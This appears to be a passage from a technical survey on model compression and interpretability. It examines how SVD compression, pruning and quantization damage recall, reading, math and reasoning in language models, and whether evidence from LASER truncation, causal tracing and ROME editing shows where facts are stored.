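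Average scores can hide a large loss in one ability. When Xv and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, the model kept 93% of its average accuracy on seven tests but only 77% of its accuracy on math questions. *Efficient One-shot Compression via Low-Rank Local Feature Distillation* (Sy, Cerisara and Illina, 2025) reports that Mixtral-8x7B kept over 95% of its performance after losing 10 billion parameters, but this does not rule out serious damage to a single skill.

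### Facts, reading and common sense

Sundrani and colleagues report results by test for four models after removing up to 20% of the parameters with activation-weighted SVD. NQ-Open consists of factual questions without a source text, so the model must recall the answer from its weights. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options. In BoolQ, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage, and in PIQA it chooses between two ways of doing an everyday physical task. The table shows accuracy before compression and after removing 20% of the parameters.

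| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 26.0 → 13.5 | 30.7 → 18.9 | 29.0 → 8.6 | 25.7 → 8.4 |
| MMLU | 41.3 → 29.3 | 52.1 → 44.1 | 62.1 → 24.8 | 62.0 → 33.6 |
| BoolQ | 77.8 → 71.4 | 80.1 → 81.3 | 81.3 → 53.5 | 83.4 → 75.8 |
| PIQA | 78.1 → 75.1 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 79.7 → 74.1 | 80.1 → 74.7 |

Llama 2 7B lost almost half of its accuracy on NQ-Open and very little on PIQA, which suggests that compression deletes facts first and spares reading and common sense. But the tests have different floors. Random guessing scores about 0% on NQ-Open, 25% on MMLU and 50% on the other two. Dividing each loss by the model's original lead over guessing gives a fairer comparison:

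| Share of lead lost | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 48% | 38% | 70% | 67% |
| MMLU | 74% | 30% | 100% | 77% |
| BoolQ | 23% | none | 89% | 23% |
| PIQA | 11% | 4% | 19% | 18% |

Common sense still survives best, but MMLU scores now fall further than NQ-Open scores in three of the four models. Llama 3 8B fits least well with the idea that facts are lost first. Always answering "yes" would score about 62% on BoolQ, so the model's score of 53.5% is no evidence that it can still use the passage in its prompt, yet it could still recall some facts from its weights.

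The damage also depends heavily on how the deletions are distributed across matrices. Sundrani and colleagues chose a separate rank for each matrix. When they instead removed the same 20% from Llama 2 7B by compressing every matrix equally, accuracy fell to 0.5% on NQ-Open and 62.9% on PIQA.

Scores near chance can be very misleading about the effects of compression. In *Characterizing the Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-off of Low-rank Decomposition in Language Models*, Moar, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2024) used Tucker decomposition, which for a single matrix amounts to a truncated SVD, to cut every matrix in selected layers of Llama 2 7B to rank one. Removing 9% of the parameters lowered accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 points on most tests. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose and fell as they removed more, and rose to 32% with 96% of the parameters gone. The nearly destroyed model may have been guessing,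 since guessing scores about that well on this test. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that difficult tests may be "friendly to the decomposition".

### Math and multi-step reasoning

Xv and colleagues included MathQA, a set of math word problems with five answer options. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with 20% of the parameters removed:

| Test | Before | After | Share of lead lost |
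|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 49.6 | 38.0 | 39% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 57.1 | 49.3 | 24% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 31.0 | 29.8 | 20% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.0 | 52.4 | 12% |
| PIQA | 76.9 | 73.8 | 12% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 83.5 | 80.4 | 5% |
| WinoGrande (resolving a pronoun) | 67.8 | 67.0 | 4% |

Compression damaged math most. Answer length can't be the reason, because the model only had to rank five given options. Qwen3-14B lost a similar share of its lead over guessing on MathQA, falling from 56.5% to 43.9%. Llama 2 7B fell only from 28.2% to 27.5%, but it started just eight points above guessing and had little math ability to lose. The curvature edit that Merullo and colleagues applied to OLMo 2 7B also damaged arithmetic much more than logical reasoning.

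The best breakdown of how compression affects longer chains of reasoning comes from a study of pruning, which sets individual weights to zero instead of reducing a matrix's rank. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested it on competition math (AIME 2024), formal logic (FOLIO), puzzles about someone's schedule (Temporal Sequences), and questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue), which it had to answer without a source text.

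| Weights removed | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning, because scores on MuSiQue collapsed first. They also conclude that scores collapse earlier on harder tests. That is enough to explain the MuSiQue result, since MuSiQue was the hardest test for the original model and AIME the next hardest. The MuSiQue scores are also imprecise. They move in steps of one point, which suggests the test had about 100 questions, so the fall from 14% to 6% would be about eight answers.

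Accuracy on a hard test can fall first even if compression disturbs every ability equally. Suppose the correct answer to each question scores higher than the best wrong answer by some margin, and compression changes every margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A question with a margin of 3 then flips to the wrong answer about 0.1% of the time, while a question with a margin of 1 flips about 16% of the time, even though the deleted components held nothing specific to it.

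Errors also compound over several steps. A model that gets each step of a 20-step solution right 98% of the time finishes without a mistake in 67% of cases. If accuracy per step drops to 95%, that figure falls to 36%. The same damage would therefore lower the score by three points on a one-step test and by 31 points on a 20-step test. MuSiQue scores are affected in a similar way, because an answer that depends on three facts can fail when the model has lost just one of them.

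### The same questions with and without the answer

A fair comparison of recall and reading should keep the questions as similar as possible. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, came closest to this. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and tested them in three ways:

- with no supporting text, so that the model had to recall the answer;
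- with a text that contained the answer;
- with a text that contained a made-up answer, which the model had to give in place of the true one.

They then measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. Without a supporting text, the limit was 30% of the weights on TriviaQA and 40% on WebQuestions. With a text that contained the answer, it rose to 50% on a filtered version of TriviaQA and 60% on Natural Questions. When the text contained a made-up answer, the limit was 70%.

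The TriviaQA comparison is good evidence that recall is more fragile than reading, because the questions come from the same source and the answers are similarly short. But a question is easier when the text contains the answer, and a model can often still answer easier questions after more disturbance. Using made-up answers prevents the model from answering correctly from memory. However, pruning may make this version easier in one respect, because as the model's memory of the true answer weakens, it interferes less with using the answer in the text.

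Even if recall is more fragile, that doesn't necessarily show where the model stores facts. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared large models with smaller ones trained separately. The smaller models had no weights removed, so deleting a storage site can't explain their weaker recall. It seems more like a general effect of having fewer parameters, perhaps because thousands of unrelated facts take more capacity than a method for finding an answer in a text.

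*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with artificial data. GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on either patterned or random number sequences. Under quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, the models forgot random sequences far faster than patterned ones. Number sequences have no subject matter or wording, so differences in those can't explain the result. But each model was trained on only one kind of sequence, so the experiment addresses how much precision each kind of data needs, not which part of a shared model holds it.

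But the order isn't universal. *KMIR* (2022), a benchmark of 184,348 questions for an older generation of models, reports that compression preserves the amount of knowledge well but harms a model's ability to identify and reason with it. None of these three studies used SVD, and their percentages don't apply to it. In Sundrani and colleagues' experiments, removing 10% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B lowered NQ-Open accuracy from 26.0% to 22.1%, a relative loss of 15%.

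### Calibration text, code and less common languages

Activation-weighted SVD protects the directions that are strong in a sample of text called the calibration text, which is often narrow. Like earlier methods, *Zero Sum SVD* uses 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2. That is about half a million tokens of English Wikipedia articles, which contain little code or text in other languages.

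A method that uses a sample of text to choose which components to delete could damage an ability first simply because the sample left it out. If code hardly appears in the sample, the method may delete a component that responds to code, even if that component is among the strongest in the weights. With a sample of computer programs, it might instead delete a component that responds to English prose.

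The effect seems to appear even between two kinds of English text. When Wang and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B using a sample from WikiText-2, log-loss rose by 0.33 per token on Wikipedia text and by 0.77 on web pages. Code and less common languages would presumably suffer more, but the breakdowns above, from Sundrani and colleagues, Xv and colleagues, and *AA-SVD*, don't include code or any language other than English.

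Similarity to the calibration text can't explain the whole order of damage. Sundrani and colleagues also calibrated on WikiText-2, and BoolQ takes its passages from Wikipedia while PIQA is about household tasks, yet PIQA held up better in three of the four models. A useful experiment would compress the same model several times, using equal-sized calibration samples of prose, code, math and text in another language, one per run. If the ability that degraded first changed with the sample, then degrading first in a single experiment would be weak evidence about where an ability is stored.

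### Which matrices keep the most rank

If low-rank compression harms a model less when some matrices keep a higher rank than others, the best allocation of rank might show which matrices matter most. Two of the groups above trained this allocation and left the model's own weights unchanged. Sundrani and colleagues gave each singular value a trainable number that determines whether to keep it, and minimised

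$$L = \alpha L_{\text{distillation}} + \beta L_{\text{compression}} + \gamma L_{\text{variation}}.$$

The distillation term measures how much the vectors in the middle and at the end of the network differ from those of the original model. The compression term rewards deleting singular values, and the variation term discourages skipping between neighbouring ones. Xv and colleagues instead trained a cut-off for each matrix, using next-token loss on 256 short samples of web text.

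Both groups found that the query and key matrices of Llama 2 7B need comparatively little rank. Sundrani and colleagues report the same for their other models. They also report that early layers have low ranks and that the feed-forward input and output matrices stay mostly uncompressed. In Xv and colleagues' version of Llama 2 7B, the value, gate and feed-forward output matrices often stayed uncompressed, while the first three and last two layers kept less rank.

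The pattern was different in Qwen3-8B, where the key matrices mattered more, the middle layers lost more rank, and the last two layers showed no clear drop. (The paper describes Qwen3's feed-forward input matrix as relatively unimportant in one paragraph and as one of the most important in the next.) A rank allocation that suits one model therefore doesn't show where transformers in general store their abilities.

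A matrix that stays whole may not need all its components. Storing an $m \times n$ matrix as two thin ones saves space only if the rank $r$ satisfies

$$r(m+n) < mn.$$

A square matrix of width 4,096 has to lose half its rank before low-rank compression saves any space, and a feed-forward matrix in Llama 2 7B, with dimensions 4,096 and 11,008, has to lose about 27%. If only a tenth of a matrix's components can be removed, it is better to keep all of them. Xv and colleagues added a term to their training objective that encourages keeping matrices whole, and far fewer stayed whole without it.

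Rank is also a poor measure of how much the model depends on a matrix. When Moar and colleagues cut all the matrices in either of the first two layers of Llama 2 7B to rank one, average accuracy fell by 43%, compared with about 3% for one of the last three layers. Cutting only the query matrices to rank one, but in all 32 layers, lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Yet learned rank allocation keeps some of the lowest ranks in early layers and query matrices. The results are compatible if the model needs only a small number of components from each of these matrices, more than one but perhaps no more than a few hundred.

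The learned allocations are meant to preserve the model's behaviour on general text, where components that predict "the" after "of" are worth keeping. This would explain why they also seem to conflict with LASER's gains from truncating a late feed-forward matrix.

The components worth keeping for recall aren't necessarily the largest. Sundrani and colleagues compared two versions of a compression method, one that had to keep the largest weighted singular values and one that could keep any. At 20% compression, the second version did better on every test, with a gain of about four points on open-domain questions.

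### Whether the damage is specific

An order of decline is weaker evidence of specificity than a double dissociation, in which two interventions harm two abilities in opposite patterns. Sundrani and colleagues' results for Gemma 7B contain a partial case. They removed 10% of the parameters in two ways, once with their own method and once with an earlier one called Adaptive Rank Selection, without its usual retraining:

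| | NQ-Open | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.7 | 62.0 |
| Sundrani and colleagues' method | 13.2 | 49.6 |
| Adaptive Rank Selection | 15.3 | 29.4 |

The earlier method preserved slightly more factual recall but left the model close to guessing on MMLU. A general loss of quality can't explain this, because the model that did better on one test did worse on the other. It is still hard to say which ability the earlier method damaged, because MMLU also tests recall of facts from the weights. The difference may lie in choosing between options rather than in knowledge. The earlier method's lead on NQ-Open was also only two points, and Sundrani and colleagues' method scored higher when they removed 15% or 20%.

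Zhang and colleagues provide a clearer case that damage in different places can harm different abilities, though they used quantization rather than rank reduction. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, they stored just one feed-forward input matrix at three bits per weight. Doing this in the first layer reduced accuracy on AIME from 42.2% to 6.7% but barely changed accuracy on Temporal Sequences, from 81.5% to 80.4%. Doing it in layer 31 of 32 reduced Temporal Sequences to 64.4% but AIME only to 33.3%, a drop of about three problems out of 30.

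The first-layer result, however, suggests that such damage may not show where an ability is stored. The first layer probably doesn't store competition math. AIME solutions are long, so a small error in processing each token has many chances to make them go wrong. That explanation fits the first layer but not layer 31, where compression hurt performance on the puzzles more.

Which part of a model appears to matter more can also depend on the compression method. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) tested two LLaMA-based models, Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B. At 30% to 50% sparsity, pruning the attention matrices did more harm than pruning the feed-forward matrices, even though the latter contain more parameters. With 8-bit quantization, the feed-forward matrices were more sensitive. The models and tests were the same, so the reversal shows that sensitivity depends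 partly on the kind of damage. Using sensitivity to locate knowledge would therefore give different answers for the two methods.

Retraining offers another check, because information that compression has really deleted should not return unless the training data supply it. Sundrani and colleagues applied SVD-LLM to Llama 2 7B, removed 20% of the parameters, and then fine-tuned the compressed model on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers:

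| | NQ-Open | MMLU | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.0 | 41.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Compressed | 5.9 | 23.8 | 44.4 | 66.1 |
| Compressed and fine-tuned | 11.8 | 27.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |

Accuracy on NQ-Open doubled after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Alpaca contains some facts, but probably not the answers to that many NQ-Open questions. Much of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the compressed weights, and fine-tuning restored the model's ability to retrieve it or to give it in the expected form. More than half of the original accuracy did not return. That information may have been lost, or longer training may repair the damage.

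## Whether a sensitive matrix is where knowledge is stored

GPT-J answers about 5,700 more CounterFact questions correctly after LASER truncates one matrix in its last feed-forward layer. This improvement does not show that the matrix stores something about those facts, because a matrix can also change factual answers by suppressing an answer that comes from elsewhere in the model, promoting a rival to it, or controlling which stored information the model uses.

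### Changing an answer without storing it

The final token scores are sums of contributions from every layer, so a late layer can override an answer supplied by the rest of the model. Suppose that GPT-J's last feed-forward layer adds 0 to the score for "Dutch" and 2 to the score for "the", and the rest of the model adds 5 and 4, respectively. GPT-J then answers "the", which scores 6 against 5 for "Dutch". Removing the layer changes the answer to "Dutch", even though the layer contained nothing about Paul Citroen.

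Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found this kind of suppression in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They gave it 225 prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of X is" and measured the probability of the right capital after each layer. The probability rose late in the network, then fell sharply at the end. In the last layer, most attention heads added frequent tokens such as "and" and "a", and the feed-forward layer pushed the residual stream towards the frequency-weighted mean of all token vectors. Blocking the first effect and subtracting the second raised the probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 25.93%.

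Lv and colleagues explain the suppression as a hedge against confident wrong answers, which training penalizes heavily. Removing such a hedge should make general predictions slightly worse, as LASER does. The suppression was also weaker when the prompt contained worked examples, and truncation stopped helping on GSM8K once the prompt contained four examples.

A layer can also be essential to the right answer without storing the fact. In GPT-2 small, the capital first outranks the country at the feed-forward step of layer 10. Lv and colleagues fitted that layer's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus an intercept, and the intercept pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital (cosine similarity 0.946 within the plane of the two words). If the intercept is the same for every prompt, as in an ordinary regression, it can move the model from countries to capitals in general,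 but it can't select Paris for France. That choice must come from something else in the residual stream. One source is an attention head in layer 9, whose matrices produce some correct capitals from the country's token vector alone.

It also matters which matrix is truncated. LASER's best truncations of GPT-J are all in the input matrix $U_{in}$. If a feed-forward layer works as a memory, $U_{in}$ determines which entries an input activates, and $U_{out}$ contains what those entries add to the residual stream. Truncating $U_{in}$ to 40 components leaves $U_{out}$ unchanged, but the layer can then respond to only 40 directions of its input. A changed answer may therefore mean that the input activates different entries, even though all of them are still stored in $U_{out}$.

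### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

The best-known evidence that particular layers store facts comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their first method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors.
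2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its clean value.

The increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of the restored vector.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also helped, but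 this is to be expected because those vectors nearly encode the answer already.

Meng and colleagues hypothesise that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

If that is right, LASER's best truncation for CounterFact acts at a different position. The truncated matrix is in the last block, so no later attention step can carry what the feed-forward layer adds at the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Truncating it can therefore affect the answer only at the final position. The last layer might hold further facts that it retrieves there, but it can't be doing the recall that tracing detects.

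Tracing follows information through activations, and to connect it with weights the researchers developed rank-one model editing (ROME). It treats the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that maps a key $k$, which identifies a subject, to a value $v$, which contains its properties. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It averages the layer's hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts, which gives the key $k_*$.
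2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token.
3. It changes the matrix to
$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$
where $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys from a sample of Wikipedia.

The matrix $\hat W$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ limits how much the outputs for other keys change. The update has rank one, but it need not match any singular component of $W$.

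On 10,000 records from a question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing with ROME, compared with 22.2% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, but only 47.2% of its edits carried over to a paraphrase. On CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues created to test such edits, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without spreading to other subjects, while each of the other methods failed at one or the other.

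These results show that a middle layer can store a fact. They are weaker evidence of where the original fact was stored, because ROME searches for whatever value produces "Paris". That new value could override the original fact even if the original was stored in another layer.

### Editing success does not follow tracing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ROME edits a fact best at the layers where tracing locates it. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completes correctly, traced each one through the layers, and edited it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

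They also measured how much of the variation in success each factor explains:

| Factor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The middle figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore be the gap between the last layer and the rest, and where nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, which answers part of this objection. ROME's high scores are still informative, because they show that it could overwrite facts almost anywhere in the network, although tracing placed many of those facts outside the range that editors normally use, for example in layers 1–3 and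 16–20.

The exception is the last layer, which is the one LASER truncates for CounterFact. Hase and colleagues number it 28 because they count from 1. ROME makes its change at the subject's name, and in the last layer a change there can't reach the answer, so this exception is not evidence that the last layer lacks facts.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), Datta, Liu and Chhabra tested newer models, including Gemma 3 12B from 2025. They edited facts at every layer and looked for the single layer that worked best across a whole dataset. On WikiBio, where editing was hardest, edits to Gemma 3 had a success rate of 85.4% at that layer, compared with 68.2% at layers chosen by causal tracing. For GPT-2 XL, the rates were 82.6% and 68.9%. The comparison favours the single layer because they chose it using the test questions, but they also found that a layer chosen on one dataset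 usually works well on another. The best layer differed much more from model to model than from fact to fact, which is hard to explain if an edit succeeds by reaching the place where a particular fact is stored.

The average result of tracing has held up better than the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. In all four, the strongest early effect was in early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers to edit in the diffusion models overlapped with that region but did not match it exactly, so they chose each model's layers by testing them.

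Tracing looks less reliable for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three different wordings. Rewording a sentence about the Space Needle moved the tracing peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but a fact's place in the weights can't depend on the wording of the prompt. The traced layers also vary with the kind of knowledge. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the formulas and descriptions of general rules to layers 2–4 and specific instances of them to layers 13–15, both far from layer 27.

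Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise a more general doubt about whether a successful edit shows where knowledge is stored. They re-examined an earlier claim that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, encode truthfulness. With the original method, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, editing those heads worked far better than editing 16 random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as training all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five were just as effective.

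The first comparison included a random control and passed it, but the conclusion was still wrong because the original edit happened to suit the chosen heads. A LASER search has much less freedom than a trained edit, since it can only delete and has about 500 options. But it tests only one way of altering each matrix, and another might work equally well in layers where truncation does nothing.

### How many facts one component would have to hold

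Even if a matrix does store facts, its singular components may not be the units of storage. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied how many facts a matrix can hold. They give every subject $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length one in $d$ dimensions, and every answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$, one matrix stores all $N$ facts as a sum:

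$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top.$$

Looking up a subject then gives

$$We_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'}\cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x')}.$$

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from other facts. In the score of a wrong answer, nearly all of the $N$ interfering terms are about $1/d$ in size with random signs, so their sum is about $\sqrt{N}/d$ in size. The right answer scores about 1, which is higher as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that a matrix of rank $m$ can hold about $md$ facts, as can a feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units. Capacity therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

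A feed-forward matrix in GPT-J, with dimensions 4,096 and 16,384, has 67 million entries but at most 4,096 singular components. The theorems give a rate of growth rather than a count, but if the matrix stored one fact per 100 entries, for illustration, it would hold about 671,000 facts, or 164 for every component. The facts would not be divided up among the components, because the piece $u_{f(x)}e_x^\top$ for a single fact points in random directions and so overlaps slightly with all of them. On this theory, no single component stores Paul Citroen's native language, and deleting one component slightly alters every fact in the matrix. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, a single component sets the score of the generic token. One component can hold a prediction that thousands of prompts share, but there are too few components for every unrelated fact to have its own.

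LASER's most severe truncations keep 40 of 4,096 components, which should cut a matrix's capacity to about 1%. Truncating GPT-J's last input matrix this much nearly doubled accuracy on CounterFact, and Sharma and colleagues report that the model still correctly answered the questions it had got right before. If the matrix had been nearly full of CounterFact's facts, spread evenly over its components, truncation would have destroyed most of them. Most of these facts must therefore be either elsewhere or in the 40 leading components. Capacity alone can't rule out the second possibility, since 40 components still contain about 819,000 numbers and CounterFact has only about 20,000 facts.

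The theorems apply to simplified models with random, fixed vectors and at most one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. They show what some choice of weights could store, but provide much less evidence about where training puts facts in a real model. In the one-layer transformer, either attention or the feed-forward layer could store the facts if it was large enough. Nichani and colleagues also analysed training in a simpler attention-only model and found a stage at which it predicts answers from the relation alone. Asked for a person's native language, a model at that stage would name some language regardless of who the person was. That may be relevant to LASER's trailing components, which often produced a wrong answer of the right type.

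Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, extend the theory to vectors that cluster together, as they do in real language models. They prove that a feed-forward layer with $P$ parameters can store about $P/\log P$ facts, which is the best possible rate. For randomly spread vectors, the lead of the right answer over any wrong one is at least

$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

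where $F$ is the number of facts and $c$ a constant. As the layer fills up, every lead shrinks. Clustered vectors shrink the leads further, because similar subjects activate one another's answers. A general disturbance to the matrix would then reverse the facts with the smallest leads first, so losing a fact after a deletion need not mean that the deleted components held it.

This picture depends on packing many facts into few dimensions. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), the feed-forward memory uses perpendicular vectors and gives each pair of subject and answer its own three hidden units. Facts would then have definite locations, but GPT-J's 16,384 hidden units would cover only 5,461 pairs, or every combination of about 73 subjects and 73 answers. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2026 construction whose size grows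 only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so a memory may not always need to grow in proportion to the number of facts it stores.

### Whether factual tasks agree on a site

If LASER's best truncation showed where facts are stored, different factual tasks should lead to the same matrix. Sharma and colleagues describe three of their eight tasks as tests of world knowledge and factuality. These are the best settings they published for those three, each given as the layer number followed by the retained fraction $\rho$. All nine are in the input matrix $U_{in}$.

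| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 8, 0.8 | 27, 0.01 | 28, 0.05 |
| WikidataQA | 7, 0.4 | 27, 0.01 | 27, 0.01 |
| FEVER | 3, 0.4 | 24, 0.01 | 30, 0.2 |

The best layer to truncate is the same for the two tasks with open-ended answers in GPT-J, and one layer apart in the other two models. The best layer for FEVER, a task of judging whether a claim is true, is three layers from both in GPT-J, two or three in Llama 2, and at least four in RoBERTa. The amount deleted varies even more than the layer. On CounterFact, the best truncation deletes a fifth of the components in RoBERTa and 99% in GPT-J. In Llama 2, the best truncations for the three tasks keep 204, 40 and 819 components, each in a different matrix.

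The form of the answers explains the agreement in GPT-J better than their content does. CounterFact and WikidataQA both require the model to produce a name, and Sreeram and colleagues also found that GPT-J's open-ended tasks share a best layer, while FEVER has a different one. The best matrices to truncate are also nearby for tasks that don't test facts. For Epistemic Reasoning, which tests entailment between sentences, Sharma and colleagues found that truncating $U_{in}$ in layer 26 of GPT-J worked best, and this layer is between the best layers for CounterFact and FEVER.

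However, the best published setting for each task is a poor basis for ruling out a shared site. If several neighbouring layers work about equally well, small differences in the validation questions determine which one scores best. Applying each task's best truncation to the other two tasks would help. If Llama 2's setting for CounterFact gave most of the available gain on WikidataQA and FEVER, the different layer numbers would matter much less.

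### Tests that would support a storage claim

One necessary control is to delete random or mid-spectrum directions with the same total norm as the trailing components. If that improved answers as much, the improvement would not be specific to the trailing components. At $\rho = 0.01$, however, LASER deletes 4,056 of the 4,096 components, and any other set of 4,056 would share at least 4,016 of them. So it makes more sense to vary what remains, by keeping 40 random or mid-spectrum components and rescaling them to the norm of the leading 40.

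Sharma and colleagues report no such control. Their closest results are the gains from zeroing small individual weights and from removing a whole layer. Both suggest that part of the gain comes from weakening the layer, regardless of which components are removed. Staats and colleagues deleted mid-spectrum components, but from every block of Pythia at once, and they measured perplexity instead of factual accuracy.

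A double dissociation, for example between factual recall and arithmetic, would be harder to obtain, and whole-model compression has produced only partial cases. LASER's results can't provide one because its search selects truncations that improve performance on a task. One could run the same search for the truncation that damages CounterFact performance most, then test whether it also damages performance on WikidataQA and FEVER but not Epistemic Reasoning. This would need little new code and would better indicate where GPT-J stores facts than the truncations that help.

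Transplanting the components would be the most direct test. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of a model on new facts, move selected components of one matrix from the copy into the original, and ask the original about those facts. If it answered correctly, the components would carry the information, at least in combination with the rest of the model. This would also avoid much of Wang and Veitch's objection, because nobody would have trained the transplanted weights to produce the answers in the original model. As a control, researchers could transplant the same number of components from other layers of the copy.

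The closest experiment is by Garcia and colleagues, who replaced the entire feed-forward layer of a small transformer with one built to store a different set of facts. The transformer gave the new answers almost perfectly and kept the others. When they changed 10% of the facts with earlier editing methods, scores fell as low as about 30%. The layer stores the facts in that model, because replacing it alone changed the answers. But the researchers had designed the transformer to store its facts in that layer, whereas GPT-J's training did not restrict where its facts could be stored.
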